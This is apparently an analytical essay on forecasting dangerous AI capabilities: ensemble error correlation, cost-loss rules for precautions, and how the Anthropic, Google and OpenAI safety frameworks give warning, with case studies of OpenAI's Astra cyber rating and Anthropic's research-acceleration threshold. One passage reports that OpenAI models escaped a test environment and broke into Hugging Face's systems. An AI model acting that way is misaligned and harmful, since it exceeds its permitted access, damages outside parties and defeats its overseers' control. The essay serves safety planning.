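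Correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of combining forecasts. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combined forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the United States improved on a simple baseline by 34 percent. In theory, the improvement would have been 97 percent if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent. The paper attributes the gap mainly to correlated errors.

Correlation also affects whether the spread is a fair guide to the error. In a reliable ensemble, r is 0.5, because each member's error is its distance from the same outcome. Above 0.5, the members are typically closer to each other than to the outcome, and the ensemble is under-dispersed. With 30 members and an r of 0.6, the spread is 0.63s but the typical error of the average is 0.78s. Forecasters who all extend the same METR trend could therefore agree closely on a date and all be wrong.

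Language models seem to have highly correlated errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the formula above, averaging all three therefore reduces the error variance about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts. All three also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

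Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because the error on a yes/no question depends on the outcome, which is the same for everyone. Two people who always answer 50 percent have identical errors, even if they forecast independently. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from earlier research and may not be directly comparable. The three models are also old, and newer ones could differ more.

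### Choosing the members

For squared error, an exact identity relates the accuracy of an average to the accuracy and diversity of its members:

error of the average = average error of the members − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and their mean. If one forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance, another gives it 50 percent, and it happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. The combined forecast of 70 percent has a squared error of 0.09, which is that average minus the diversity of 0.04. Because diversity is never negative, the combined forecast's error is never larger than the members' average error, though it can be larger than the best member's.

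Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested how to choose five forecasts from a pool of five AI models, with repeats allowed. The researchers work at Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems. On 113 Metaculus questions, the best of 101 possible teams used four different models. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best score the most, by 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points because the two gave such similar forecasts. These differences are small and have no error bars, and the researchers chose and scored the best team on the same questions.

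A weaker forecaster can improve an ensemble more than a stronger one if its errors are less correlated with those of the other forecasters. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also makes this point. If a forecaster has an error variance of 1, averaging with an equally accurate forecaster whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first's reduces the variance only to 0.95. Averaging with an independent forecaster whose variance is 1.5 reduces it to 0.63.

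But adding a bad enough forecaster makes the average worse. An independent forecaster with a variance of 4 would raise the combined variance to 1.25, above the better forecaster's own variance. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against the professionals, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Wilson reports that teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten.

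Giving weaker members less weight can solve this problem. Weighting the forecaster with a variance of 4 at 20 percent would reduce the combined variance to 0.8. But setting the weights requires a record of past accuracy like the one Metaculus has for its bots, and nobody has such a record for forecasts of most dangerous capabilities.

Human and AI forecasters might complement each other if they make different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes an experiment in which people forecast better with an AI assistant, even when researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The experiment did not establish why. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters already tended to err on the same topics as the language models, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. This overlap disappeared in later questions, but both results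 rest on only five question categories.

An AI system that copies human forecasts adds nothing to a human team. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, argues in *Not So Fast* that nobody has examined whether the top AI systems forecast independently or mostly combine market prices. Averaging a market price with a copy of itself gives the same price, but their agreement could look like confirmation. One precaution is to have the AI systems forecast before they see any human numbers. The survey also reports that giving each AI forecaster different evidence prevents herding, and that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of identical ones.

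### Checking an AI ensemble for reliability

None of the studies discussed so far has checked whether the spread of an ensemble of AI capability forecasts matches its errors. Nguyen and Fithian did something similar when they repeatedly fitted their statistical models to four fifths of the task families and scored the predictions on the rest. But this tested predictions of how AI systems that METR had already measured would perform on unfamiliar tasks, not predictions about future systems.

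A proper check of whether an ensemble's spread matches its typical error would need forecasts in the form of probability distributions, members and weights fixed in advance, and many outcomes at each lead time. With n independent outcomes, the uncertainty in the typical error is about 1/√(2n) of its value, so detecting a typical error 20 percent larger than the spread takes about 50 outcomes. Only seven one-year forecasts fit between 2019 and 2026 without overlapping, enough to detect a typical error about 50 percent larger than the spread. Issuing a new forecast every month would help little, because one-year forecasts issued a month apart have eleven months in common.

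Three-month forecasts would produce 50 outcomes in about 12 years, but they would not show whether the ensemble is reliable a year ahead. Forecasting several capabilities at once would also help less than it seems. If the errors on ten capability measures are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the ten outcomes provide about as much information about reliability as 2.4 independent ones.

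Weather centres get extra cases by running today's model on past dates. People who forecast AI capabilities can do the same with trend lines, but they may favour curve shapes that they already know would have worked. AI systems that make forecasts have a similar problem, since they may have seen the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27 percent of the questions as likely cases of this.

The outcomes would also have to be measured on one consistent scale, but METR has replaced its tasks as models outgrew them. Each new measurement has its own error, which can make a reliable forecast look overconfident. For example, if the ensemble's spread is one doubling of the METR time horizon and the later measurement has a standard error of half a doubling, the typical miss will be 1.12 doublings even if the ensemble is perfectly reliable.

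## How much warning evaluations and forecasts give

A reliable ensemble gives a probability, but someone still has to decide whether a 10 percent chance of a dangerous capability is enough to start building safeguards. Farmers make the same kind of decision about frost, and meteorologists have a simple rule for it that compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

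Forecasters score a hit when they warn of an event and it happens, a miss when it happens without a warning, and a false alarm when they warn and it doesn't happen. The table below uses invented data for 100 cases, each covering one dangerous capability over one year.

| | Capability arrives | Capability does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 hits | 27 false alarms |
| No warning | 2 misses | 63 correct silences |

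These forecasters warned of eight of the ten arrivals, a hit rate of 80 percent. They also warned in 27 of the 90 cases without an arrival, a false-alarm rate of 30 percent. Because arrivals are much rarer than non-arrivals, 77 percent of their warnings were false. The chance of an arrival is 23 percent after a warning and 3 percent without one.

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. Someone who acts pays C whatever happens. Someone who does nothing loses p × L on average, where p is the probability of the event. Acting is therefore cheaper when

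p > C ÷ L

A farmer who can spend $5,000 to protect a crop from a frost that would cause $100,000 in losses should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 5 percent. If the chance is 6 percent, protecting the crop is the right decision even though the frost usually won't come.

### A severe loss and a weak forecast

For dangerous capabilities, L is very uncertain, but the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biology experts, *AI and Biological Risk*, gives a starting point. The experts raised their estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused catastrophe from 0.3 to 2.3 percent if AI gives non-experts substantial help with making influenza virus, obtaining DNA and planning an attack. A catastrophe meant more than 100,000 deaths or more than $1 trillion in damage. At $1 trillion per catastrophe, the two extra percentage points add $20 billion a year to the expected loss.

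The remaining numbers are invented. A set of safeguards costs $0.5 billion and removes half of the extra risk, so L is $10 billion and C ÷ L is 5 percent. A long pause in training prevents the same loss but costs $3 billion, so its C ÷ L is 30 percent. The next table gives the total cost of four policies over the 100 cases above.

| Policy | Safeguards | Long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | $100 billion | $100 billion |
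| Always act | $50 billion | $300 billion |
| Act on every warning | $37.5 billion | $125 billion |
| Act only when the capability will arrive | $5 billion | $30 billion |

A developer who builds safeguards only after a warning does better than one who always or never builds them, even though three quarters of the warnings are false. The same warnings are too weak to justify the pause. Forecasts of this quality change the right decision only for precautions that cost between 3 and 23 percent of the loss. Cheaper precautions are worth taking all the time, and more expensive ones aren't worth taking even after a warning.

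That range narrows as lead time grows. At the skill horizon, the chance of an arrival is 10 percent with or without a warning, so the warnings are useless. The safeguards are still worth building, because 10 percent is above the 5 percent threshold that justifies them. If the potential loss is severe enough, the base rate alone can therefore justify action beyond the skill horizon.

In the example, false alarms lead developers to spend $13.5 billion on safeguards for capabilities that don't arrive that year. They may also lead developers to ignore later warnings. If each false alarm makes a developer 10 percent less likely to act on the next warning, after nine in a row there is a 39 percent chance that it acts on the tenth warning. The forecasts then become less useful, even though their accuracy hasn't changed.

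The probability at which a developer will act also depends on how much of the loss it bears. A developer pays the full cost of a safeguard, while most of the loss from an attack falls on other people. If it expects to bear only $1 billion of the $10 billion loss, it will wait until the probability of an attack reaches 50 percent, ten times the level at which a government should want it to act.

### Notice in the companies' frameworks

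Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each capability requires. All three companies rely mainly on tests of existing models, and they gain warning time by responding somewhat before a model reaches the dangerous level.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has the most explicit warning system. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations" and compares the results with an alert threshold. The threshold is set below the critical level to catch models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the threshold if progress makes the safety buffer too small. After an alert, Google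 draws up a response plan. This usually means adding safeguards, but if the model turns out to be far from the critical level, Google may only update the threshold. Version 3.1 also added lower Tracked Capability Levels for some risks.

A buffer that lasts until the next assessment leaves no time to build anything. To have safeguards ready, a developer would need

buffer = (assessment interval + preparation time) ÷ doubling time + margin for error

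Suppose a capability doubles every four months, assessments are six months apart, and a safeguard takes ten months to prepare. The alert threshold then needs a buffer of 4 doublings, 1.5 for the gap between assessments and 2.5 for preparing the safeguard, before any margin for error. A buffer of only 1.5 doublings would give an alert before the capability arrived, but perhaps only a day before. Google's alert thresholds depend on the next assessment, not on preparation time, and the company may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant capability level.

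The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, set a numerical buffer of a sixfold margin in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates of how further development would affect capabilities. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because the science of evaluations was too immature for confident predictions about how large the buffer should be.

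A fixed buffer in compute also covers less calendar time when progress speeds up. In the policy's example, the rate of progress doubles, so effective compute grows 81-fold a year instead of 9-fold. A sixfold buffer then lasts about five months instead of about ten.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, if the risks come from automated research or from a model pursuing harmful aims of its own. These deadlines limit how long the public can remain unaware of a dangerous model, but they do not require Anthropic to warn anyone before the model exists. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to stop training at a certain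 threshold unless it could be certain of safety, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. A High rating can serve as advance warning of Critical. For AI that improves itself, for example, OpenAI says it must have made significant progress on the security and safety work that Critical will require by the time a model reaches High.

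OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a safety margin. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because the testing may not have brought out the model's full abilities.

Forecasts have a smaller role than the companies once planned. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, promised forecasts of future risks so that the company could "develop lead times on safety and security measures." The European Commission is now discussing whether to explicitly require such forecasts under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies would have to estimate when their future models may exceed the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached, according to Digital Watch's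 *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. The Commission is also considering forecasts that combine estimates from across the industry. The errors in those estimates would probably be correlated, since the companies watch the same trends.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for cyberattack

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI said publicly that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level of cyberattack capability (Coulton, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg, 2025). It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, so the warning was correct and came about two months ahead.

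The Critical level is far more demanding. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what they would be.

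On the evening of 6 August 2026, sixteen months after publishing that framework, OpenAI concluded from a few days of tests that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, let other work continue, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

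Some of the preparation had already begun because of an accident. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models other than Astra had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It accepted this substantial C while the Critical rating was still uncertain.

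According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the rating on 1 September. In the company's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks from users trying to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

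The public therefore had 27 days' notice of the release and no notice of the model's creation. None of OpenAI's announcements in August or on 1 September cites an earlier forecast of when a model would reach Critical. The safeguards also took longer than four weeks to develop, because OpenAI built them on protections it had been improving with each release since February. If OpenAI had started from nothing in August, it would probably have needed to delay the release much longer.

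OpenAI based the rating partly on expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The tests don't show how often Astra would succeed against an alert security team, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal from using the model for such attacks.

Tests by outsiders can give earlier notice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network, about five months before OpenAI released Astra. But nobody could have known in April how long the gap would be.

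Someone who tracks results on only a very difficult network may see every model fail until the next major model succeeds on every attempt. If the institute tested enough models on each of a series of increasingly difficult networks, forecasters could estimate the interval between one level and the next.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's policy sets two alternative conditions for automated AI research. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three parts:

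1. Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without them.
2. It is plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Because Anthropic counts a doubling that it merely expects, a forecast could trigger this threshold before any measurement did.

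In the first week of November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for acceleration. Days later, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. Cotra relied on METR's assessment, which found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and that AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

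METR's staff did see that evidence and were more cautious, though about an earlier date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

The published figures cannot settle the dispute over whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold of 2, because 2 lies well inside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that Bot Mutiny gives for METR's estimate. Reading the interval as a probability distribution gives a roughly 40 percent chance that the true figure exceeds 2, not counting the uncertainty from METR's choice of method. By the cost-loss rule, that chance justifies any precaution that costs less than 40 percent of the loss it prevents, so the dispute matters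 mainly for the most expensive precautions.

Most forecasters had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Even *AI 2027*, whose predictions for 2025 were too fast, had expected this much acceleration to come several months later. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which would have warned a careful reader that the threshold was close.

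The threshold also changed while people were trying to forecast it. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Since July, a steady or slowing rate of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic excluded such trends because they might continue without accelerating. It acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." A forecast made in March was therefore about a different event from the one Anthropic described in November.

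For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, complete logs of all critical AI development, and red-teaming (attacks by its own staff) that finds more weaknesses than its outside testers do. It published a roadmap for such work in February 2026 but calls the goals "not hard commitments." Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February, a little over eight months before the filing and less than five months before 15 July. If METR is right about July, a six-month safeguard project begun in late February would have finished about six weeks late.

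The low risk in July makes that delay less serious. An early-warning threshold should come before the danger, so Anthropic may have lost some but not all of its preparation time. Nobody knows how much remains, because that depends on whether progress keeps accelerating.

### Acting on forecasts or on measurements

The table compares the first public notice with the event for the thresholds in the two cases.

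| Threshold | First public notice | Event | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in cyberattack | 10 December 2025 | Release in February 2026 | about 2 months |
| OpenAI, Critical in cyberattack | 7 August 2026 | Release on 3 September 2026 | 27 days |
| Anthropic, acceleration of AI research | early November 2026 | Possibly crossed by 15 July 2026 | possibly 3.5 months too late |

Only the first notice came from planning ahead. The second followed a test of a finished or nearly finished model, and the third followed an acceleration that had been under way for months. Three notices from two companies are a small sample, but none would have left enough time for the ten-month safeguard in the earlier examples.

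There are still good reasons to act only on measured capabilities. Outsiders can repeat a test, whereas a forecast depends on judgements that are easy to skew. A company has an incentive to forecast slow progress if it wants to release a model, and fast progress if it wants tighter rules for its competitors. Forecasts also have a poor record for the thresholds that matter here. Even the early signs that Howe found inside small networks gave false alarms at first. Measurements can also lead to quick action, as when OpenAI changed its handling of Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion.

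A developer that gets too little notice can also gain time by pausing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) called for the company to pause further deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise testing, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before safeguards were ready.

But a pause stops only the developer's own models. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped its pledge partly because of competition, and that an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors moved ahead. A pause also doesn't help a hospital or power company that has to repair its systems before someone else builds a similar model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. It lists insecure software, weak access controls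 and underfunded maintenance among problems that have lasted for decades, and organisations cannot fix these in 27 days.

Measurement is especially slow when the danger is a rate of progress. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If a company waited three months to confirm this before preparing, AI would meanwhile have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists.

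A test result gives warning only when combined with a forecast of how much better the next model will be. When OpenAI treats a model as Critical because it cannot rule out that the model has reached that level, it is also acting on a probability. The remaining question is how probable a dangerous capability must be to justify each action.

By the cost-loss rule, weak forecasts are enough to justify precautions that are cheap compared with the loss. Forecasts matter most for precautions that take a long time, such as isolating research computers, building monitoring systems and repairing old software. Most of that work is useful even if the dangerous capability arrives years later than forecast, so a false alarm wastes little. Stopping a large training run is expensive, but a developer can do it in a day, so the developer can usually wait for a measurement. The exception is a model that could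 do serious harm during training or testing, before the measurement is finished, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

For that case, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement doesn't depend on forecasting a particular capability. Developers would bear its cost on every run, including the harmless ones, so in the cost-loss table it is a decision to always act. It makes sense if the documentation costs little compared with the probability of harm multiplied by the loss, and it would protect people from capabilities that forecasters miss.
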